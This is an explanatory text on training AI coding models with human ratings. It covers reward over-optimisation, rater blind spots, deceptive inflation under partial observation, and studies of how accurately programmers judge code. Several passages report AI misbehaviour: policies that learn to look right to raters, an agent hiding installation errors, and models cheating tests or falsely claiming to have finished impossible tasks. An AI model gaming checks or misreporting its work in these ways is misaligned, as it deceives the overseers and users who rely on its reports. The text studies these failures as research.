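Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on code, with unit tests in place of raters. They trained a small language model on short Python problems and flipped test results at random. Flipping a result with probability s has the same average effect as answering at random with probability 2s, because a random answer is wrong half the time. With 20 per cent of results flipped, the model scored within one percentage point of a model trained on clean results. At 30 per cent it lost about two points, and from 40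 per cent its score dropped substantially.

These losses are uncertain because the researchers measured them on only 90 problems, with a few runs per setting. At 20 per cent noise, the true loss could be nearly three points. The software also drew new flips each time a problem came up, so no particular kind of faulty program benefited from them for long. Plesner and colleagues note that their artificial noise does not model a checker that consistently misses the same kinds of error.

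### Errors that training can exploit

To see what a blind spot does, suppose raters approve or reject each program. Let c be the share of programs that are correct, t the chance that a rater approves a correct one, and f the false positive rate, which is the chance that a rater approves a wrong one. The share of programs that win approval is

$$\text{approval} = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

The numbers in this table are invented.

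| | Correct (c) | Approval of correct programs (t) | False positive rate (f) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| More programs are correct | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Wrong programs look better | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The model in the last row gained the most approval without writing any more correct programs. A million ratings would only make the estimate of 0.70 more precise.

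The comparison is slightly unfair, because f rose by 20 points and c by only 10. At the start, each extra point of c adds t − f, or 0.6 points of approval, while each extra point of f adds 1 − c, or 0.5. Which way training goes depends partly on which change is easier for the model to make, and we can't work that out from the equation. But every gain in misleading raters weakens the incentive to be right. Once f has reached 0.5, an extra point of c adds only 0.4. If 90 per cent of the programs are already correct, raising f from 0.3 to 0.5 adds only two points of approval. On a task the model cannot do at all, c stays at zero and the model can raise approval only by misleading the rater.

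In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) start from the same equation and work out how training unfolds over time. They analyse a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In their model, the share of correct answers grows if t is greater than f, stays the same if they are equal, and shrinks if t is less than f. When t is greater, mistakes slow training but don't change where it ends. They found the predicted boundary when they trained a small model to write Python using artificially corrupted rewards.

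The invented rater looks safe by that rule, since 0.9 is well above 0.3. But f is an average over all the wrong programs, so it changes when training changes the mix. Rad and colleagues allow for this drift and say their rule gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

In another invented example, 50 out of 100 programs are correct, 35 are plainly wrong and 15 are wrong but look right. Raters approve 90 per cent of the correct programs, none of the plainly wrong ones and all of the wrong ones that look right. They therefore approve 15 of the 50 wrong programs, so the false positive rate is 0.3, as before. In this simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of program by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent.

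| Rounds of training | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but looks right | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 15% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 0% | 46% | 94.6% |
| 20 | 29% | 0% | 71% | 97.1% |

Approval rises throughout, while correctness rises in the first round and then falls. The first round removes the plain failures. After that, all the remaining wrong programs are disguised, f is 1.0, and the disguised programs slowly replace the correct ones. If raters approved only 80 per cent of the disguised programs, the share of correct programs would keep rising. Raters can therefore miss a fault most of the time and still train a model away from it, as long as they approve correct programs even more often.

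*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on test suites with naturally occurring mistakes. Wrong programs did not become more common overall in any of three model families, as Rad's rule predicts for tests that are too lenient but still better than chance. These averages hid the fact that close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on tasks that could have been identified in advance.

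### Selecting by an imperfect score

Reward models give scores rather than approvals, and the simplest way to use them is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N outputs, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove how much this gains when score and true quality are jointly normal, meaning roughly that both follow bell curves and a straight-line trend connects them. Let r be their correlation, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Then

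$$\text{quality} = r \times \text{score} + \sqrt{1-r^2} \times \text{remainder}$$

The remainder is the part of quality that the score does not reflect. Selection depends only on the score, so the remainder of the chosen output is zero on average. The expected gain in quality is therefore r times the expected highest score among N draws. For N = 16 the expected highest score is about 1.77, so with r = 0.5 selection gains about 0.88 standard deviations of quality. A score that tracked quality perfectly (r = 1) would gain 1.77, which would take nearly 3,000 outputs to reach with r = 0.5.

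In this model, quality never falls as long as r is positive, because the expected highest score keeps growing with N and quality grows at r times that rate. This holds even if the ratings have a systematic bias, such as one toward long comments, provided that quality still rises with score in a straight line. The score then overstates quality by a growing amount, but more selection still helps. Quality can fall only if the trend bends so that outputs with the very highest scores are worse than those with somewhat lower scores.

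*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised against an imperfect reward model. Paying people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection with N as high as 60,000. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

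For best-of-N, one formula fitted the gold score well:

$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here d is the square root of D, which measures the drift from the starting model. The number α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the loss, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

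Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. In their experiments, penalising drift worked like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

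No rater made a mistake in this experiment, because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. The whole fall came from the smaller models' failure to reproduce its judgements. The experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want, for which the paper cites the robot hand that only seemed to grasp. According to the reinforcement-learning formula, spreading the same amount of training over several rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons in each round, should raise the final score. But this would not correct the raters' own mistakes, because the comparisons only record what raters think of the new outputs. If raters approve disguised faults, the new data will contain the same mistake.

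Later researchers found the rise and fall in other kinds of training:

- Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The quality of its summaries, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the model drifted, and loosely constrained runs often peaked after a quarter of the data. The largest model showed little or no fall with one of the three methods.
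- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, which are written lists of scoring criteria. On medical questions, an independent score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 of training and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72 per cent. The detailed scoring guides that Leike recommends for fuzzy tasks could have the same weakness.

A more accurate reward model is not always a better one to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason before they score with ones that score immediately. The reasoning models did better on a fixed set of examples, but this advantage usually reversed once a language model was trained against them. Larger reward models, however, produced better results.

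More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the drift that the developer permits. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4. Letting the model drift much further than log M gains nothing more and risks a fall. Their experiments, with a large reward model in place of raters, fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. They also added random errors that changed 33.6 per cent of the labels, and the growth followed the same curve with a slightly looser fit. They have not yet tried it with human raters, or by training a language model on the scores.

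None of this means true quality must fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, which does no harm because it still ranks the outputs correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for best-of-N and one related method, as selection gets stronger, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

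Reddy M and Karmakar tested a learned judge on tiny programs. The judge counted which operations a program contained and never ran it, much like a rater who goes by appearances. Among programs built from six arithmetic operations, the quality of its choices peaked at around 512 candidates and was lower at 2,048, while choices made by running the programs kept improving throughout. In a second experiment with a much larger range of programs, the quality of the judge's choices levelled off instead of falling.

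### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters make some mistakes because they see only part of what the AI did. When an AI agent installs software or edits files, for example, the rater may see only a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who forms a belief about the unseen part and otherwise compares outcomes sensibly. Ordinary RLHF then favours whatever looks best to that rater, even with unlimited comparisons.

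The paper's main theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same record. If the behaviour that RLHF favours differs from the truly best behaviour, the favoured behaviour must have at least one of two faults. It may lead raters to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real value so that raters underestimate it less, which the paper calls overjustification. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

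One of their examples is an agent that can hide error messages while it installs a program. Suppose the rater values a failed installation at −3 if the error is visible and −4 if it is hidden, and values no attempt at 0 (again invented numbers). An empty log could mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the rater thinks each is equally likely, they rate the empty log at −2, which is better than the −3 for a visible error, so the agent learns to hide its errors. Showing errors earns a better rating only if the rater believes that more than three in four empty logs come from hidden failures.

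Raters can also do harm by being too suspicious. In another example, an empty log usually means success, and a rater who distrusts it teaches the agent to print long reports that nobody wants to read.

Training can sometimes correct for this by taking into account what the rater saw and believed. In a small simulation, this correction led to the best behaviour in three out of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But it needs an accurate account of the rater's beliefs, and some information is missing from the ratings. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal that the rater objects to switching them off.

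The theorem does not quantify the harm, and the tests used a simulated rater in very simple settings. Still, the theorem seems to fit code quite well. A program that catches every error and returns a plausible default value can look tidier in a sample run than one that stops with a warning, and its faults may show up on inputs the rater never tried.

### Faults that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute applied similar reasoning to plans for having AI agents do alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), they argue that such research could mislead people even if no agent intends sabotage. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers. If reviewers have systematic blind spots, training discourages the errors they notice and leaves the others, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers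 are least likely to catch.

In another invented example of this effect, a model's programs contain 100 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 92 of the 120 faults, or 77 per cent. If training then removes 90 of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, 30 faults remain. The same reviewers, with the same catch rate for each kind of fault, now find 11 of them, or 37 per cent.

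The programs in this example are much better after training, so hidden errors can make up a larger share of the remaining errors without becoming more numerous. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that optimisation could also make errors harder to spot over time, and that AI research might contain more errors after human review than comparable human work. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Adding reviewers would help only if they tended to miss different errors, because an error that all of them miss would still be approved.

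The paper cites developers' reports on coding tasks that are impossible to complete, so c in the approval equation is always zero. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. The equation predicts an incentive for this kind of behaviour, but the figures don't show that training on human approval caused it.

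Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields, later work or experience exposes errors that reviewers missed. They worry about alignment because the first sign of a missed error there could be the release of a dangerous system. Errors in ordinary software usually come to light earlier, when programs crash or users complain, though a security hole may give no sign until somebody attacks it.

### Conditions for success

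These derivations suggest six conditions under which training on people's ratings should improve the work itself:

1. Raters answer attentively often enough, and there are enough of their ratings. Because q − ½ = (1 − e)(p − ½), random answers never reverse a preference, but they make it more expensive to detect, and impossible if every answer is random.
2. Raters approve correct outputs more often than any kind of wrong output the model can learn to produce. A low average false positive rate is not enough, because in the example with three kinds of program, training moved towards the one kind that raters always approved.
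3. Getting the task right is an easier way to win approval than looking right. The approval equation puts the rewards for the two at t − f and 1 − c, so the prospects are best when raters are hard to fool and the model already succeeds often.
4. Training stops, or fresh comparisons arrive, before the score and true quality part ways. The curve that Gao and colleagues measured has a peak, but the rising score gives no sign of it, so the developer needs some other measure of quality.
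5. Raters see whatever makes an output good or bad. Otherwise, by the theorem of Lang and colleagues, the behaviour that training favours will either be the best available or involve deceptive inflation or overjustification.
6. Somebody measures the raters' mistakes on outputs from the trained model, using a check that does not share their blind spots. In the example with 120 faults, reviewers who had caught 77 per cent before training caught 37 per cent afterwards, and their own ratings would not have revealed the change.

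## Experiments on how well people rate code

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns n separate empty lists, so that a shop can keep one list of orders for each of its n customers. A model writes:

```python
def make_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

A rater who runs `make_lists(3)` sees `[[], [], []]`, which looks like the three empty lists the user wanted. But the multiplication sign creates three references to a single list, so when the shop adds a lamp to the first customer's orders, the lamp appears in all three customers' orders. A correct version, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, builds a new list each time.

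Running the function exposes this fault only if the rater sets n to at least 2, adds something to one of the lists and then looks at the others. A unit test that compares the output with `[[], [], []]` still passes, because Python compares the contents of the lists and doesn't check whether they are separate. A rater who only reads the code has to know how Python multiplies lists, and someone who doesn't know has no reason to suspect such a short line.

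### What makes code hard to rate

A rater who calls a program correct is claiming that it works on every input it may receive, usually after trying only a few. The number of routes through a program grows quickly with its length. A program with 20 independent "if" statements has 2²⁰ routes, or about a million, and a rater who spent one second on each would need about 12 days to follow them all.

Testing code with 20 branches often does not require running every route through it. If the branches do not affect each other's results, two well-chosen runs can exercise both sides of all 20. But some faults appear only when several branches go a particular way together, as they might for a refund on a discounted order in a foreign currency. A fault that depends on ten branches appears on only one route in 1,024.

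Some requirements appear neither in the request nor in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers looked for a single planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found the textbook bugs on every run, including a page count that was off by one and a leap-year rule that mishandled centuries. When the bugs broke rules of a specialised field that the code did not state, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the rule and the model. The sample was very small and no people took part, but a human rater who does not know a rule would also struggle to notice that a program breaks it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a similar problem. In 32 per cent of the cases analysed, a model approved a wrong function because it lacked the information that the function had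 to use particular parts of the surrounding project.

Programs also call libraries, collections of ready-made code that the rater does not see on the screen. A rater who knows Python well but not the library has to look up what each call does or assume it does what its name suggests.

Running the program would settle some of these doubts, but it isn't always practical. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) list the obstacles in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. The code may be a fragment, it may take too long to run, or it may need a graphics processor or exact versions of other software, which a rater has to work out from the code.

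Most of these problems don't arise in simple cases. A ten-line function with two independent branches has four possible paths, and a rater can try all of them. The request can state everything that matters, the function uses only parts of the language that most programmers know, and it runs in under a second. Researchers mostly experiment with functions like this because they can establish the right answer, so their results tend to show how people rate code under fairly good conditions. Short code can still mislead raters, though. The shared list example has no branches, but a rater can wrongly approve it because they don't know a single fact about Python.

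### Choosing between two short functions

Liu, Nguyen and their co-authors, a team working at Amazon, also produced one of the most detailed measurements of human raters. They built CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs. For 1,219 of these pairs, something other than opinion determines which program is better:

- In the correctness pairs, one program was a human-written solution to a short exercise. The other was a language model's attempt that had failed a large set of tests.
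- In the efficiency pairs, the researchers counted the instructions that the processor carried out.
- For the security pairs, they took programs in which an automatic analyser had found a weakness, had OpenAI's GPT-4o repair them, and ran the analyser again to confirm the repair.

Eighteen software developers rated the code. About two-thirds had a degree in computer science, and 95 per cent had more than two years of programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. The published scores count an undecided pair as half right. The last three rows of this table remove this half credit, using the margins the researchers print beside their scores.

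| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 660 | 352 | 207 |
| Average time per rater | 6.8 minutes | about 9 minutes | about 9 minutes |
| "Very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Published score | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |
| Right | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| Undecided | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Wrong | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |

Three developers rated each pair and averaged 7.8 minutes each, so a pair took 23.4 minutes of working time and cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. In 2017, raters made 5,000 comparisons in about five hours. At 7.8 minutes each, the same number would take 650 hours, even with only one rater per pair.

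The developers seldom chose the wrong program when judging correctness. When a majority preferred one program, the majority was right 93 per cent of the time. A more common error was failing to see a difference between the programs, which wastes expensive ratings but does not push training in the wrong direction.

The security score of about 60 per cent was little better than chance, though the developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program. They chose it in about 3 per cent of pairs, compared with the half expected from random guessing, and called almost three-quarters of the pairs equally secure. Training a model on such ratings would do little to make it avoid the weaknesses. None of the developers reported low confidence on any of the three kinds of task, so a plan to send a security expert only the pairs they doubted would have left the expert with none of these to check.

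All three raters made some of the same mistakes. In one security pair, both programs looked up a running process by a number the user typed. The unsafe version passed the user's text to the shell, the part of the operating system that carries out typed commands, so a user could type a command that deletes files instead of a number. All three developers preferred that version. In a correctness pair, all three overlooked that the request concerned only lower-case letters. A fourth rater with the same background might well have done the same. In another pair, the faulty program failed only when the input was zero, and the developers could not tell the two programs apart.

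The developers did better when they had to follow a whole procedure. In one example, two programs meant to extend a word into a palindrome differed only in the direction of one search. The developers chose the correct program, while two language models chose the faulty one and gave false reasons.

Several features of the test made the task easier than rating code for RLHF. The functions were short, three people voted, and each correctness pair contained exactly one correct program, whereas in actual training both programs may be wrong. A single rater would probably have scored lower than the scores in the table, because if three raters make independent mistakes and each is right 75 per cent of the time, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time.

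The researchers also removed the comments from the code, which may have raised or lowered the scores. Comments can help a reader follow a program, but they can also describe what a faulty program was supposed to do rather than what it does. People had written the correct programs and models had written the wrong ones, so raters may have been able to tell them apart by style. In the security pairs, the "right" answer came from an automatic analyser that looks for risky patterns. Some of the pairs that developers called equal may have contained a pattern that posed little danger in that program.

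In 2024, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues gave the same pairs to language models. The best of them scored 68.9 per cent on correctness, well below the developers, but 99.5 per cent on security. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Claude Opus 5's five most important findings covered 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught before accepting the change, and 64.2 per cent of those that human reviewers had missed and that came to light only afterwards. The model did worse on large company projects.

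The paper adds that people and the model together would catch 82.1 per cent. This is the average of 100 and 64.2, as expected if the human reviewers are counted as catching all the bugs in the first group and none in the second, so it does not measure how often people notice bugs. Listing five suspected faults is also a different task from choosing between two programs, so the study does not show whether models have overtaken the 2024 developers, or by how much.

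### Searching for faults by reading

Software engineers measured how well people find faults in code long before language models wrote it. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985), Basili and Selby had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in small programs. The study compared three methods: reading the code, testing it against its description, and testing until every statement had run at least once.

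According to the summary in *Defect Detection Efficiency A Combined Approach* (2014), the professionals found more faults by reading than by testing, while the students found faults at about the same rate with all three methods. Reading worked best for faults in how parts of a program connect, and testing against the description worked best for faults in the order in which steps run. Readers also estimated most accurately what share of the faults they had found, which is more encouraging than the confidence of the CodePrefBench developers. However, when researchers later pooled the results of several such experiments, both kinds of testing did better than reading.

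Even trained readers miss many defects. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers who read however they liked found about 43 per cent of the defects, and reviewers with a checklist found about 35 per cent, a difference that was not significant. The paper calls these results low and cites an average of 57 per cent for inspections of code and design documents.

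These rates seem much worse than the 85 per cent in CodePrefBench, but choosing between two programs is more forgiving than finding a fault. Imagine a rater who spots the decisive fault with probability d and otherwise guesses. The chance of choosing the right program is then

$$\text{accuracy} = d + \frac{1-d}{2}$$

A rater who finds 43 per cent of faults would choose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time, and one who finds 57 per cent, 78.5 per cent of the time. To reach 84.9 per cent, a rater has to find about 70 per cent of the faults, which is plausible for three people who each spend several minutes on a short function. Raters who miss many faults can therefore still supply useful comparisons, as long as they guess at random when they see nothing wrong. If they instead favour the program that looks more polished, and that is usually the faulty one, their accuracy can fall as low as d,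 the share of faults they find.

### Judging what an AI wrote

Some researchers hope to spare people from reading whole programs by having a model write assertions. An assertion states in a line or two a condition that a function's result must satisfy, and the program stops with an error if the condition is false. A person then only has to judge whether the assertion is right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, could judge such assertions.

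The researchers took 26 short functions and gave each one a correct and an incorrect assertion, all written by OpenAI's older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, the function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The incorrect assertion skips all pairs of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself. For the list 2, 2, the function correctly returns true because the gap is zero, but the assertion stops the program with an error.

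Participants recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. In the approval equation, t is therefore about 0.74 and the false positive rate f is 0.51. Ratings like these would still favour correct assertions on average, but by a much smaller margin than the invented rater's 0.9 against 0.3. Accuracy also varied widely between functions, as the results for four of them show.

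| What the function does | Approved the correct assertion | Approved the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the elements that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Reports whether two numbers lie closer than a limit | 77% | 82% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can form a balanced one | 18% | 18% |
| Checks whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |

Programmers approved almost every assertion they saw for the first function and rejected almost every one for the third, so a model would learn little from their ratings in either case. For the second, they approved the incorrect assertion slightly more often than the correct one, and training on ratings like these makes wrong outputs more common. The researchers had selected these functions for a follow-up because they were extreme. Each figure rests on only about 14 answers, so one or two people answering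 differently could reverse the order in the second row. The wide gap in the fourth row shows that people judge some assertions well.

The programmers had little sense of when they were wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. They took 97 seconds on average to accept an incorrect assertion, and 123 seconds when they caught the mistake. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do well.

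The researchers had expected explanatory comments in plain English to improve people's judgement, but even accurate comments made no significant difference. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions seem to have done some harm. Participants who saw them were right 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent without any comment, yet they felt more confident. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) calls this drop anecdotal, although accuracy was significantly lower than with accurate comments. Earlier research cited in the paper had found that explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations are wrong.

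Kaufman and her colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud, to find out how people reached their answers. When these programmers judged an assertion to be wrong, they usually worked through an example on which it failed, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone who sees nothing odd in `[[]] * n` will not look for a case that breaks it. The programmers relied partly or wholly on intuition in 12 of their 50 answers, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with only 4 of the other 38.

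*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people read code more carefully when they think a machine wrote it. The researchers used a camera to track the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. The same passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so any difference came from the label alone.

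Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by about 15 seconds (60 per cent) on a passage of 25 lines. But their eyes moved in jumps of the same length as before. The researchers treat jump length as a sign of thoroughness, because readers make shorter jumps when they examine code closely than when they skim. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, although the recordings showed only that they had spent more time on it.

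Twelve of the 32 also changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and checked the style, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. If raters behave the same way, the faults they catch will depend partly on their opinion of AI. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

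In existing software, people and AI agents seem to notice different bugs. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that agents found with those that the software's maintainers had fixed. The bugs the maintainers fixed were more often visible failures or departures from the documentation, while the agents found more logical errors with subtle effects. Only about 7 per cent of the agents' findings matched a bug the maintainers had fixed, but the researchers considered about 85 per cent of the findings to be real bugs. They estimate that at the current pace, more than two-thirds of those real bugs would go unfixed for at least ten years.

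This doesn't prove that the maintainers couldn't see the subtle errors. They may have known of some but had more urgent work, and users can only report what they notice. The effect on a model that learns from people's reactions is similar, however, because the model isn't penalized for an error that nobody complains about.

### Correctness, quality and taste

So far, a "better" program has meant one that works, or one that is faster or safer. When raters pick the program they prefer, their choice may reflect any of these qualities or something else. It helps to separate three things that a rating may measure.

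| | Question for the rater | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | Does the program do what the request asks on every input? | An input on which it fails |
| **Quality** | Is it fast, secure and easy to change? | A measurement, a successful attack, or experience of maintaining the code |
| **Taste** | Which program do you like better? | Only the opinions of the people who will use the code |

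Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025), in *CodeAlignBench*, studied how developers choose between two programs that both pass the tests. The Apple team recruited 30 developers with 3 to 16 years of experience, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript. Seven language models had written solutions to programming puzzles, and the researchers kept only those that passed every test. The developers chose between two such solutions by whatever standard they liked, or said they had no preference. They then wrote instructions that would turn the program they had rejected into one they would have accepted. To check for consistency, the researchers repeated five of the tasks and threw out the answers of anyone who had changed their mind.

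The catalogue contained 228 instructions after vague and contradictory ones were removed. Most concern how the code is built. The largest group consists of instructions to restructure code while keeping the same logic, such as by splitting a long function into parts. The paper gives the size of this group as 104 in one place and 114 in another. Another 54 instructions concern better performance, 32 concern cosmetic changes such as clearer names, and 29 concern using a different algorithm. Only 6 concern correctness, such as handling unusual inputs.

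That number is low partly by design, since the researchers had already discarded every program that failed a test. The catalogue lists distinct instructions but does not show how often developers wanted each one. It does suggest what an RLHF rater will attend to when two programs both seem to work. Some developers wanted more comments and others fewer. Some wanted the logic in separate functions, and others wanted small functions merged into the main code. Each request may have suited its particular program. Where it did not, the developers disagreed about taste, and a reward model trained on all their preferences would learn a compromise.

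CodePrefBench gives a rough idea of how often developers agree on such choices. For the part of the benchmark without known answers, three developers compared two programs by the same model for each of 309 tasks and picked the one they would rather use. The researchers dropped the pairs on which the developers had conflicting preferences, which left 145, fewer than half.

This is not a failure of the raters when the goal is to match programmers' taste, because programmers are the authority on the style they like, just as a chosen audience is on the jokes it likes. RLHF suits that goal well.

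*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes preferences that have a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those that do not, such as efficiency and conciseness. Nobody can be sure that a program is the fastest possible, because someone may yet find a faster one. The experiments support training differently for the two kinds. Imitating good examples was enough when the best answer could be verified, and adding training on comparisons brought little benefit and sometimes did harm. For the other preferences, the comparisons helped the model improve on its examples. The researchers built these comparisons from a collection of programming problems without asking raters, so the result is about the form of the training data and does not show how reliably people rate code. Even when the fastest possible program is unknown, timing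 two programs is a quick way to find the faster one. The CodePrefBench developers, who judged efficiency mostly without such measurements, chose the slower program in about a fifth of the pairs.

A rater's single vote combines all three. A vote for a tidy but faulty program may mean that the rater missed the fault or considered it minor, and the reward model receives the same signal either way.

The appearance of code can also mislead reward models. Liu, Nguyen and their co-authors trained models to choose between programs without comments, then tested them on the same pairs with the comments put back. Accuracy at judging correctness fell from 63.0 to 59.1 per cent for one model and from 59.5 to 53.3 per cent for another, which is close to guessing. The researchers suggest that good-looking comments made faulty code more convincing.

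In the same experiments, the two models judged security more accurately when the researchers told them to judge it. With that instruction, they chose the safer program in 95.2 and 91.8 per cent of the security pairs, compared with 82.6 and 73.9 per cent when they were given no criterion. Asking human raters about correctness, security and style separately might help in the same way, and would at least show which of the three a vote was about. But the question alone won't help raters spot a weakness if they don't know what one looks like.

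## Experiments that trained language models on human approval

The programmers in these studies rated code from models that had not been trained on their approval. In RLHF the ratings change the model, which then writes different code, so raters may become less accurate as training goes on. To test this, researchers have to train a model on approval and then measure approval and quality separately. OpenAI's early experiments with summaries and everyday requests had good results on both measures. A later experiment with code raised approval but barely changed correctness.

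### Summaries that beat the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a young man asks for tips before a first date at the beach. Summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and a good one conveyed the post's content to a reader who would never see it.

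ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It matched raters' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated human ones, but no more often than chance on pairs from the model trained on ratings. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a reward model. As with the backflip, people can write a rule for summarising, but the rule misses much of what they want.

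In an earlier OpenAI project, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the text, and the model learned to write summaries that raters scored highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept comparing the raters' choices with their own. Raters agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs of summaries (±2 points), about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent, ±4 points). The project took thousands of hours of rating, and the published collection contains about 65,000 comparisons.

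Raters then compared the models' summaries with those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summary by a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) 61 per cent of the time. They preferred the summary by a model ten times larger, which had only imitated human summaries, 43 per cent of the time.

Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length cuts their lead over the human summaries by about five percentage points, though people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time. The comparison with imitation also favours RLHF a little, because the researchers could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human writing for the imitating model. Better data of any sort might have closed part of the gap.

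The reward model had learned to judge content to some extent. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But it was too biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

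Too much training made the summaries worse. The researchers trained a series of models increasingly hard against an early reward model and had people judge the results. Quality rose and then fell, until the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. Because the judges noticed the decline, OpenAI could tell when to stop by asking the same kind of people whose ratings it had trained on. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a large reward model in place of human raters.

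### InstructGPT

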